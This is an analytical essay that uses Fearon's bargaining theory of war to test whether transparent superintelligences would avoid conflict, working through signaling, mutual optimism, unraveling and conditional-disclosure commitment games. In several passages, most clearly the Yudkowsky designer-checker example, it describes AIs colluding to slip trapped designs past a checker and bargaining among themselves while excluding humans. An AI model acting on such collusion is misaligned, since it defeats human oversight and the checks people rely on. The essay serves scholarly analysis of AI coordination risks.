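# The bargaining theory of war and whether transparent superintelligences would avoid conflict

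## What is claimed about superintelligences, and why is war a puzzle?

The bargaining theory of war, from the field of international relations, treats war as a failure of negotiation. War destroys lives, money and territory, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to agree on that ending without fighting. The inefficiency puzzle is why wars still happen when some deal would leave all parties better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon put the puzzle into a short mathematical model and sorted the possible answers.

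Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since asked a similar question about superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. They imagine a future in which several superintelligences with different goals coexist. They expect these AIs to settle disputes peacefully, because the AIs could inspect one another and bind themselves in ways that governments cannot. They also expect humans, who can do neither, to have no part in the settlements. Fearon's theory is a natural test of the expectation of peace, since it narrows down what has to go wrong before rational parties fight.

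### The claim and its origin

The best-known version of this claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Item 34 describes a world of humanity and 20 superintelligences with different utility functions. A utility function scores each outcome by how much an agent wants it. Yudkowsky thinks an obvious equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

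The sentence contains two claims, that the AIs would not fight one another and that humans would be outside their bargains. Either could be true without the other. Superintelligences might keep the peace under common rules that also protected people, or they might fight among themselves while agreeing only that humans do not count. The evidence for the two claims also differs. Whether the AIs would fight depends on what they can learn about each other and promise each other, while the exclusion of humans depends on what humans can verify and what they have to offer.

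In item 34 Yudkowsky explains only why humans would be excluded, which is that they cannot reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence. His reason to expect peace comes in item 35, where he argues that sufficiently advanced AIs could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or about probability distributions over what that code might be. He is arguing against the proposal that people could keep control by playing different AIs off against each other. Suppose people ask one AI to design a nanotechnological system and another to check the design for traps. The designer secretly wants a universe full of staples and the checker secretly wants one full of paperclips. According to Yudkowsky, the designer could commit itself to share half the universe with any agent that lets its design through. The designer would not need to know what the checker wants, and the checker would need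 only to verify that the commitment was real, which a human-level mind could not do.

Yudkowsky adds a version for readers who distrust the decision theory in that story. In this version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its blueprint, and a superhuman checker can see that the new superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The new superintelligence is a joint successor, which is an AI that several AIs build to pursue an agreed compromise between their goals and hand their resources to.

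The idea of a joint successor predates Yudkowsky's list. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but creates agency costs, the losses that arise when employees and managers pursue their own ends instead of the owners'. Dai suggested that AIs would find merging much more attractive than companies do. Two AIs could build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and assets to it. The new AI would have no private ends, so there would be no ongoing agency costs.

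Under Dai's proposal, each AI would need to verify the new AI only once, during its construction. Dai thought this much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running, presumably because both parties can watch the new machine being built, whereas an existing machine has a history that the other party did not observe. Dai wrote that, if this analysis was right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent. Minds that cannot merge could instead modify themselves to share a utility function, but Dai noted that they might need a trusted third party to verify and enforce the change, and that there would be no third party once only two groups were left.

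In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws that protect humans. This was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared people facing a future of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in, who should care mostly that the inhabitants obey the law. Hanson argued that if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property, humans could live comfortably on their savings. On Dai's view, the exclusion of humans partly follows from the peace among AIs, because the better the AIs' own methods of cooperation are, the less they need any institution that humans also belong to.

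A more recent statement is *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It suggests that AIs might come to trust each other by inspecting each other's minds for an intention to steal. If that proved hard, they might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that represents both. Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain that there will be several comparable AIs. They think one AI might get far enough ahead of its competitors to control the world alone, though they consider this hard to predict. The question of war between superintelligences arises only if no AI does so.

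All of these texts are informal arguments about what very capable minds could do. None of them models a dispute between two AIs, with a prize, a chance of winning and losses from fighting, and Dai ends the 2019 post by asking readers whether they agree that AIs are likely to coordinate easily. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a 2023 essay by Thane Ruthenis, lists code inspection as one of two usual arguments that AIs could coordinate. The other relies on logical decision theories, on which an agent chooses as if it were also deciding what similar reasoners elsewhere will do.

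### Some terms from game theory

Judging the claim takes a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 60% chance of a prize worth 1 and a 40% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 0.6.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. A deal that both sides prefer to war is a Pareto improvement on war.

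A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party could gain by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. A game can have many equilibria, some of which may be bad for everyone. Showing that peace among 20 superintelligences is an equilibrium would therefore establish that no single AI could gain by departing from it, but not that the AIs would reach it.

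The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

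The players could escape with a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe because the party making it either cannot go back on it or would not gain by doing so. If each could bind itself to cooperate provided that the other did the same, both would get 3. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, uses the term "commitment problems" for being unable to make credible threats or promises, and notes that much of ordinary commerce depends on solving them. A buyer may fear faulty goods, and a seller may fear not being paid. Credit cards and consumer protection rules exist partly to remove those fears, but governments in dispute have no equivalent of a credit card company.

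### Strength, preferences and decision procedures

Writers who expect peace among AIs often appeal to transparency, which here means the ability to show another party a fact about oneself in a way that party can verify. Transparency can concern three different facts, and an AI might be able to show one while hiding the others.

Transparency about strength would let an AI prove what it could do in a fight, including how much computing power it controls, what weapons it has, and what plans it has made. Transparency about preferences would let it prove what it wants, how much it values the thing in dispute, and how much it minds the damage of fighting. Transparency about its decision procedure would let it prove how it will act, for instance that it will keep a promise when it comes due.

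These kinds of transparency do not substitute for one another. An AI could count every data center its rival owns and still not know how much the rival wants the disputed resource. Complete knowledge of a rival's preferences might even reduce trust, if it showed that the rival would gain by breaking its word. A proof of what a program will do in a given situation may not reveal hardware that the program controls elsewhere. When Yudkowsky and Soares describe one AI looking into another's mind to see whether it will steal, they are describing transparency about its decision procedure. The joint successor also depends on this kind of transparency, but about the successor's decision procedure rather than either original AI's.

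### Fearon's model of war

Fearon starts from three kinds of explanation that scholars have given for war. Leaders may be irrational, and neglect or misjudge the costs. Leaders may be rational but enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or rational leaders who weigh all the costs and risks to their states may still end up fighting. Fearon addresses only the third, and treats each state as a single rational actor. This leaves out much of human history, but it makes the model easy to apply to superintelligences, because those who predict peace among them also assume that each is a rational agent with its own goals.

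Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. Any peaceful settlement gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. For now, suppose each side values a share at exactly its size.

They can also fight. A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, both greater than zero and measured in the same units as the prize. A's expected utility from war is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its costs:

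p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

B wins with probability 1 − p, so its expected utility from war is 1 − p − cB.

A prefers a settlement to war if its share is worth more than the war would be, that is, if x > p − cA. B prefers the settlement if 1 − x > 1 − p − cB, which rearranges to x < p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer peace at any x that satisfies

p − cA < x < p + cB

This set of divisions is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war. Since both costs are above zero, the range is never empty.

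If p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.15, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. Together they can expect 0.75 from a prize worth 1, because the fighting uses up the remaining 0.25. The bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.75.

| A's share | B's share | A's war value | B's war value | Who prefers war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Neither |
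| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Neither |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Neither |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | B |

Fearon explains the intuition with an example about money. Two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than $30. But any split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

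In the model, a state's cost of war, c, measures the harm of war relative to the value the state places on the prize, so a state that cares little about the territory has a high cost of war even if it expects few casualties. Two parties that are equally strong and face the same destruction may still have very different values of c because one wants the prize more. The model therefore captures preferences through c and strength mainly through p.

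In the model, acceptable deals exist, but the parties still have to choose one, and within the range every gain for A is a loss for B. Fearon considers a version in which A can seize a share and leave B to accept it or fight. If A knows everything about B, it will take the most that B will accept without fighting. In the example A takes 0.75, and B, left with 0.25, has no reason to fight. A therefore collects everything the two sides save by avoiding war. A weaker B would do worse. If A's chance of winning were 0.95 and B's costs stayed at 0.15, war would be worth less than nothing to B, and A could take the whole prize without fighting. So peace in this model can leave one side with nothing, which matters for any party as weak as humans might be beside a superintelligence.

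### What the result assumes

Fearon names three assumptions behind the bargaining range and regards none of them as especially strong.

There must be some true probability p that A would win, and the calculation above also assumes that both sides agree on its value. Fearon argues that even when their estimates of p conflict, rational states should know that acceptable deals exist, since only one probability can be the true one. But they may not know which deals those are, and if both sides are optimistic about winning, they may find no division that looks acceptable to both.

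The argument also requires that neither side be risk-acceptant, meaning that it prefers a gamble to a certain share equal to the gamble's average payoff. A risk-neutral party, as in the example, values the two equally. A risk-averse party prefers a certain half of the prize to an even chance of all or nothing, which makes peace easier. Suppose both sides value a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the prize is worth 0.5 to them and the whole is worth 1. Even if war cost nothing, A would accept any share above 0.36 and B any share above 0.16, which leaves a wide range of deals. Now suppose both sides are risk-acceptant and value a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only 0.25. With the original odds and costs, A demands at least about 0.71 of the prize and B at least 0.5. These demands add up to more than 1, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon compares a risk-acceptant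 leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.

The prize must also be divisible. If one side has to get all of it, x can only be 0 or 1, and both values fall outside the example's range of 0.5 to 0.75. A payment from one side to the other, or a concession on another issue, could make intermediate settlements possible.

When the model compares the value of war with the value of a settlement x, it also assumes that the parties will get the shares they agree on, as though somebody enforced the agreement. Nobody enforces agreements between states, and Fearon devotes much of the article to what happens when one side would later gain by breaking the deal. Superintelligences would be in the same position unless they could enforce agreements themselves. Mind inspection and joint successors would have to make the assumption true for them.

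### Why anarchy and expected gain do not explain war

Two familiar explanations of war look much weaker beside this model.

One explanation for war is anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce law. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the subject, wrote in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon accepts that anarchy matters but finds the explanation incomplete, because nothing prevents states from reaching a settlement either, and a settlement would be less destructive. Arguments from the security dilemma, the tendency of one state's defensive preparations to make its neighbors less safe, are incomplete for the same reason, since frightened neighbors still have a reason to look for a deal. Anarchy can explain a war only if some specific mechanism makes the available deals unenforceable.

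This removes one quick argument for expecting war among AIs. A group of superintelligences with no government above them would be in anarchy in this sense, but anarchy alone would not make them fight, nor would it show that they could keep their agreements.

The other familiar explanation is that states fight when they expect to gain. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, another political scientist, developed an influential formal version of this idea in the 1980s, in which war can be rational if both sides expect more from fighting than from peace. In the example, suppose that A holds 0.4 of the territory and B holds 0.6. War is worth 0.5 to A and only 0.25 to B, so A expects to gain 0.1 by attacking. This makes A's threat to attack credible, but it doesn't give A a reason to carry it out, because B would rather hand over another 0.1 or 0.2 than fight.

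Under the model's assumptions, the two sides cannot both expect to gain from war. A gains only if its present share is below 0.5, and B gains only if A's present share is above 0.75, so no starting point satisfies both conditions. When two governments do both expect to gain from the same war, one of the assumptions has failed, usually the agreement about p, and that failure is what needs explaining.

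For this reason Fearon rejects the common division of wars into those that leaders wanted and those they blundered into. Even if a leader wants a war, wins it and thinks the result justified the fighting, the war was inefficient, because both sides would have been better off with the same settlement without fighting. A war that the winner is glad to have fought is therefore as much of a puzzle as one that everybody regrets.

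Fearon finds that three explanations can account for war between rational parties. The first is private information, which is what one party knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. It can hide the bargaining range when each side also has a reason to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that all prefer to war fails because someone would later gain by breaking it. The third is indivisibility, which means that the parties cannot split the prize into shares that both would accept. Fearon considers indivisibility logically possible but less convincing, because the parties can usually reach a compromise through payments or by linking issues. In the article's abstract, Fearon writes that there are essentially just two mechanisms.

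The argument for peace among superintelligences can be stated with two premises. The first is that rational parties fight only because of private information or commitment problems, and the second is that superintelligences could remove both. If both premises are true, superintelligences would not fight. They would address private information by proving their strength and preferences, and commitment problems by proving what decision procedure they follow. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* applies the first premise to rational agents in general, citing Fearon for the view that they fail to cooperate only when one of these two problems is present.

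The second premise is about what AIs could do, and AI researchers are less confident about it than Yudkowsky is. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, also cites Fearon on costly conflict between agents that are uncertain of each other's capabilities and objectives. It says that artificial agents may have new ways to overcome this uncertainty but may also bring new kinds of it. The survey expects that as systems become more capable, incentives to keep information private will limit what they tell each other more than difficulty communicating it will.

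## How does private information cause war, and would disclosure prevent it?

In Fearon's model as described so far, A knows what a war would cost B, so it demands the largest share that B will give up without fighting. In practice A may not know this cost, because it depends partly on how much B wants the prize, which an outsider can't easily observe. A then has to choose between a modest demand that B will certainly accept and a larger one that B might fight over.

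### The trade-off between a better deal and a higher risk of war

A still has a 0.6 chance of winning and a war cost of 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to A. B is now either resolute, with a war cost of 0.05, or reluctant, with a war cost of 0.3. The probability that B is resolute is 0.3, and the probability that it is reluctant is 0.7. B knows which type it is, but A knows only the probabilities.

A resolute B expects 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 from war, so it will let A have up to 0.65 of the prize. A reluctant B expects 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and will let A have up to 0.9. The only demands worth considering for A are therefore 0.65, which either type would accept, and 0.9, which only a reluctant B would accept. A resolute B would reject anything in between, and a reluctant B would have conceded more.

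| A's demand | Resolute B (30%) | Reluctant B (70%) | A's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.65 | 0% |
| 0.90 | Fights | Accepts | 0.78 | 30% |

The 0.78 is 0.7 × 0.9 from a reluctant B plus 0.3 × 0.5 from war with a resolute one. A does better on average by demanding 0.9, so it accepts a 30% risk of a war that both sides would have given something up to avoid. This war can happen even though A has reasoned correctly and the two sides agree about who would probably win.

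Whether the gamble pays depends on how likely B is to be resolute. If that probability is q, demanding 0.9 gives A an average of 0.9 − 0.4q, which beats the safe 0.65 whenever q is below 0.625. In symbols, with cL for B's low cost and cH for its high cost, A gambles if

(1 − q)(cH − cL) > q(cA + cL)

The left side is the extra share A gets from a reluctant B, multiplied by the chance that B is reluctant. The right side is what A loses by fighting a resolute B instead of settling, multiplied by the chance that B is resolute.

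Fearon proves a more general version, in which B's cost of fighting can take any value in a range. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. A demand of 0.6 is then safe, because even a B with no cost of fighting would accept it. If A demands slightly more, it gains that amount from almost every possible B and goes to war only with the few whose costs are close to zero. A keeps raising its demand until the gain from asking for a little more equals the loss from the additional risk of war. With these numbers, A stops at 0.75, where the chance of war is 37.5%. Fearon shows that the chance of war is above zero whenever A's cost of fighting is low enough.

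If A knew B's cost, it would demand 0.65 from a resolute B and 0.9 from a reluctant one, and both would accept, so there would be no war. A's average payoff would rise from 0.78 to 0.825. The gain of 0.045 equals the average destruction that A's gamble causes, since a war with a resolute B destroys 0.15 and happens 30% of the time. B would gain nothing, because a resolute B gets 0.35 whether it fights or settles, and a reluctant B gets 0.1 whether or not A knows its cost. B therefore has no reason of its own to reveal its cost, at least while A can take the whole gain from avoiding war.

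### Why A doesn't believe what B says

B could tell A that it is resolute. If A believed this, it would lower its demand to 0.65. But a reluctant B would then make the same claim, because it would get 0.35 instead of 0.1. Since both kinds of B would say the same thing, A learns nothing from it. Fearon proves more generally that A makes the same demand in his model whatever B says, as long as the announcement does not itself reduce B's payoff and A does not pick its demand at random. The risk of war therefore does not change. A more intelligent A would be no better at telling the two kinds of B apart from this announcement.

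Fearon's historical example is the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they knew Russia would give it whether or not it meant to fight. The German foreign secretary wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Governments also have reasons to hide their willingness to fight. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany was backing Austria, because the truth would have made Germany look like the aggressor to the British public and to the Social Democrats at home. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July 1914, when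 backing down had become harder for Austria and for Russia's opponents in Berlin.

### Costly signals

An action can be more convincing than words if a party reluctant to fight would not take it. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public statements that would lose a leader support at home if they proved false. In a 1997 article, he distinguished signals that sink costs, such as military spending that can't be recovered whatever happens next, from signals that tie hands by making it more damaging to back down later.

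In the example above, a resolute B would gain nothing from being believed, because A would still leave it with 0.35. Signaling becomes worthwhile once B gets part of what peace saves. Suppose that the two sides split the savings equally whenever A knows whether B is resolute or reluctant, so that a resolute B gets 0.425 and a reluctant one gets 0.3. Suppose also that B can mobilize its army, which has a 40% chance of setting off a war, and that A assumes B is resolute if it mobilizes and reluctant if it does not.

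A resolute B that mobilizes gets 0.6 × 0.425 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.395 on average. If it stayed quiet, it would reject A's offer of 0.3 and get only 0.35 by fighting, so it mobilizes. A reluctant B that mobilized would get 0.6 × 0.425 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.295, slightly less than the 0.3 it gets by staying quiet. Only a resolute B mobilizes, so A can infer from mobilization that B is resolute. But if the risk of war were 30% instead of 40%, a reluctant B would also gain by mobilizing, and A could no longer make that inference.

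War still happens 12% of the time in this example, because the signal is believable only if sending it risks war. Fearon warns that costly signals may even increase the overall risk of war. *Signaling Strength with Handicaps* (Reich 2022) describes a less dangerous method, in which a strong state deliberately makes its own forces less effective. Stronger states fight better under such handicaps than weaker ones, so a handicap can show strength and reduce the risk of war without the state lowering its demands.

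States sometimes go to war to send a signal. A state may fight over something minor so that others will not think it easy to coerce. Fearon argues, for example, that Finland and the Chechens fought much larger opponents partly to show that they would be hard to subjugate. A rising state may also fight to prove that it is stronger than others realize. An AI whose preferences and strength were transparent to others would not need to fight such wars.

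### Mutual optimism

In an older explanation of war, the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". In Fearon's $100 example, if each side were certain of winning, war would be worth $80 to each after its $20 cost, and no split of the $100 would give both that much. Political scientists call this kind of disagreement mutual optimism.

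Fearon doubts that rational parties could reach this position just by interpreting a complicated world differently. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he holds that rational agents with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Disagreement must then come either from limits in someone's reasoning, which a superintelligence might overcome, or from private information.

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that private information is not enough to cause war either, because an opponent's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to a contest, each pays a small fee, and the higher roll wins 1 while the lower roll loses 1. If either declines, both get and pay nothing.

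A naive Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6, since each beats the average roll. But Bob would reason the same way, so if he agrees to play he must have at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then only tie or lose, so she should decline with it, and so should Bob. Anyone willing to play must therefore have a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can also only tie or lose. That leaves only sixes, but two sixes tie and both players would pay the fee for nothing, so nobody plays.

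Fey and Ramsay prove the same result for war. Their proof considers all the situations in which war would occur. If both sides choose war in those situations, each must expect at least as much from fighting as from a settlement. Adding the two sides' expectations gives

chance A wins + chance B wins ≥ A's settlement share + B's settlement share + both sides' costs

The two sides' chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their settlement shares. The inequality therefore implies that 1 is at least 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible. The proof assumes that both sides have the same prior beliefs, that they know when they are about to fight, and that either side can avoid war by choosing a settlement procedure, even when the other stands firm.

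Slantchev and Tarar argue in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that this last requirement is the weak point, because it allows one party to impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their own model, A does not know whether B's army is strong or weak. A makes an offer, and war follows if B refuses. If A thinks a strong army unlikely, it makes a low offer that only a weak B would accept. War then happens only when A is optimistic and B has good reason to be, so Slantchev and Tarar conclude that mutual optimism can cause war after all. A takes the same gamble as in the example above, except that the uncertainty is about strength instead of costs.

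Letting A make a better offer after B refuses the first one might not prevent war, even if superintelligences could exchange a great many offers before fighting. If B could always get a better offer by refusing, a weak B would refuse too, so A could no longer take refusal as evidence that B is strong. Slantchev and Tarar analyze a version in which A can always reopen negotiations and B can never fight without A's consent. There is no war in this version, but A never makes any concession, and B gets less than it could have expected from fighting. With more than two possible levels of strength, A also remains uncertain after a refusal and may reasonably gamble again.

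Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, still reject mutual optimism as an explanation. They argue that when either side can start a war, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. The dispute is partly about what counts as mutual optimism. Even if A and B agree about their relative strength, A may still gamble on whether B is resolute. The dice argument suggests that rational AIs would infer more from an opponent's firmness than people have. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their own estimate of winning after seeing an adversary stand firm.

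### When silence reveals weakness

If B could prove its strength or its costs instead of asserting them, bluffing would be impossible. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that the ability to prove a fact can be enough to get it disclosed, even when disclosure is voluntary. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and A will give B a share equal to A's estimate of that chance. If B would stay silent whatever its chance, A estimates the average, 0.5. But if B's chance is 0.8, B will prove it and get 0.8. A then infers from silence that the chance is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and offers the average of those, 0.4. B now does better by proving a chance of 0.6 as well. That lowers the offer to a silent B to 0.3, so B would also prove a chance of 0.4. B then stays silent only if its chance is 0.2, so A learns B's chance whether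 or not B discloses it.

This is the strongest argument that transparent superintelligences would avoid wars over private information. Each would reveal itself to avoid being mistaken for something weaker, even if it were uncooperative and no authority compelled it to.

The argument holds only if B can prove its strength without much burden and A knows that B can. Otherwise B may be strong but stay silent because disclosure is too burdensome or because it has no way to prove its strength. Clifton adds in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that disclosure may be computationally intractable for a complex AI, which is part of the wider question of what one AI can check about another.

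B must also gain from revealing its cost. In the original example, a resolute B gets 0.35 whether it discloses its cost or stays silent and fights, so it might do either. A could break the tie by promising a little more than 0.35 to any B that proves its resolve, and A would benefit, since each war avoided saves it up to 0.15. But once B has proved its resolve, A has no reason to keep the promise. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties who gain nothing from fully revealing their private information, and finds that the effects of letting them disclose evidence are hard to predict. In some equilibria, such a party ends up worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose.

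### Secrets that lose their value when shown

Unraveling also depends on strong parties wanting to look strong, which may not be the case in war. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) argues that a strong party wants its opponent to believe in its strength while they bargain, to get a better deal. If bargaining fails, it would rather face an opponent who thinks it is weak and is open to surprise. In Slantchev's model, a strong party may therefore pretend to be weak during the bargaining. Its opponent can then no longer treat silence as proof of weakness, so the reasoning behind unraveling fails.

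Some information is valuable only while the other side lacks it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example while studying whether an AI's public advice can help defenders without helping attackers. Two players each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1, and split it if they choose alike. With no information, each expects half of the treasure. A player who alone knows where it is expects three quarters, but if both know, each again expects half. A military plan can lose its value in the same way, since telling the enemy where the attack will come may prove that the plan was good but also ruins it.

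In Fearon's account, Japan could not easily show Russia how strong it was before the two countries went to war in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about the recent improvements in its own army. Japan was willing to compromise, and Russia might have conceded more if it had been better informed. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could have lost the advantage of surprise by explaining how it intended to win.

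*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models this conflict between transparency and security. It adapts Slantchev and Tarar's game by giving B a weak point that A wants to find. The following numbers illustrate the model.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. B wins a war with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. B knows which it is, but A thinks there is a 30% chance that it is strong. War costs each side 0.1, so a strong B accepts any offer of at least 0.5, and a weak B accepts any offer of at least 0.3. If A offers 0.5, B always accepts and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.3, only a weak B accepts, and A gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A therefore makes the lower offer, and B fights if it is strong.

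B's weak point is at one of two sites, and A does not know which. If A launched a surprise attack on the weak site, A would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.2. If A attacked the other site, A would lose 0.2, so A will not attack without knowing which site is weak.

A strong B could prove its strength at any time by letting inspectors measure its army, but the inspectors would also see its weak point. A would then leave B 0.5 of the prize and attack the weak point, so B would end up with 0.3. B gets 0.5 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

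Unraveling fails here because B must show everything or nothing. If inspectors could measure the army without seeing the weak point, a strong B would let them in and unraveling would work. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) explain this in an earlier version of the research, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. They suspect that AIs may often be unable to disclose so selectively. An AI that shares its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network without cleanly separated parts, could expose information that others would exploit.

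### Disclosure on conditions

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, B reveals its secrets to A only if A has already bound itself not to misuse them. This relies on conditional commitments, which are binding policies that make one party's actions depend on what the other has committed to.

Each party in their model has private information and chooses a device, which can be thought of as a program that acts on its behalf. The devices can read one another. Each device decides whether to disclose its owner's information to each of the other parties, and then what its owner will do. In the peaceful equilibrium, every party submits a device that follows these steps:

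1. It checks whether the other parties have submitted the agreed devices.
2. If they have, it discloses its owner's information and carries out its part of an agreed plan, which can depend on everything disclosed.
3. If one party has submitted anything else, it discloses nothing to that party and joins the others in whatever policy holds that party to the lowest payoff they can force on it.

In the example, the agreed plan could be that A leaves B 0.55 of the prize if B's army proves strong and 0.35 if it proves weak, and that A never attacks the weak point. B's device discloses everything if A's device is bound to this plan. A then averages 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.59, up from the 0.58 it got by gambling. B gets 0.05 more than before whether its army is strong or weak, and there is no war.

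The theorem covers any game of this form. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if the parties could together produce an outcome that gives each of them, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it, then some set of devices makes that outcome an equilibrium. A party that submits a different device triggers the punishment, so it can't expect to gain by switching. The outcomes the parties can reach this way include outcomes that waste nothing on war.

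Commitments would achieve less without disclosure. Suppose that A bound itself to leave 0.55 to a strong B and 0.35 to a weak one, but had to rely on B's claim about its own strength. A weak B would claim to be strong. The commitment games in earlier work by the economist Françoise Forges could therefore reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying about private information. Conditional disclosure removes that restriction, because B's device shows A the facts.

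The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The devices must be readable and must control what their owners do. A party may withhold its information but cannot fake it. All parties must start with the same probabilities about one another's secrets, and they need a shared source of random numbers for plans that involve chance. A has to be transparent about its decision procedure before B can safely disclose its own strength, so disclosure solves the problem of private information only if the commitment problem has already been solved.

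The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the parties would reach. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version of the weak-point example, B's share equals its chance of winning. With the numbers above, that gives A an average of only 0.54, less than it got by risking war. This is an equilibrium because if A switched to any other device, B's device would respond with war, which is worth 0.44 to A on average. But A would prefer devices that support a different division, and B would not.

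Another difficulty is that what A's device does depends on what B's does, and vice versa. The simplest devices avoid this circularity by cooperating only with one exact set of devices, so two AIs from different developers might fail to recognize that both are willing to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that runs the other party's program to check whether it would disclose and cooperate. The program occasionally cooperates without checking, so that the two don't simulate each other forever, but this makes it slightly exploitable. If it skips the check 1% of the time, a party could gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program.

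Sharing a program can give secrets away, because the other party may read the private information straight from the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an AI's strategy separate from the code that holds its secrets. Alternatively, each AI could put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other completely and report back only the agreed information. If a copy tried to send out anything more, the box would delete its contents.

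Clifton describes how such an arrangement might settle a dispute when one side's strength comes from secret military technology. That side would disclose its strength and the technology, on condition that the other side had committed not to use its knowledge of the technology to do harm. They would then hold a lottery, which each side would win with the same probability as it would have won the war. With a secure box, the copies could calculate and report that probability without revealing the technology to the rival, so the side with the secret would get the full bargaining benefit of its weapon and still keep the weapon.

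Clifton argues that AIs with these abilities would always have an efficient equilibrium available, so if they failed to disclose conditionally, it would be because they could not. They might lack the ability when it mattered most. Designing a more transparent successor could be slow and difficult, and an AI that worked on one while its rivals worked on getting stronger might fall dangerously far behind. Clifton thinks this most plausible early on, while several AIs are still gaining power.

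## Why can fully informed parties still fight?

Suppose A and B agree on each side's chance of winning a war, and each knows how much the other values the prize and minds the damage. In Fearon's one-round model, this is enough for peace, but that model ends with a single settlement. In most disputes, the two sides must keep dealing with each other, and either can reopen the bargain once its position improves.

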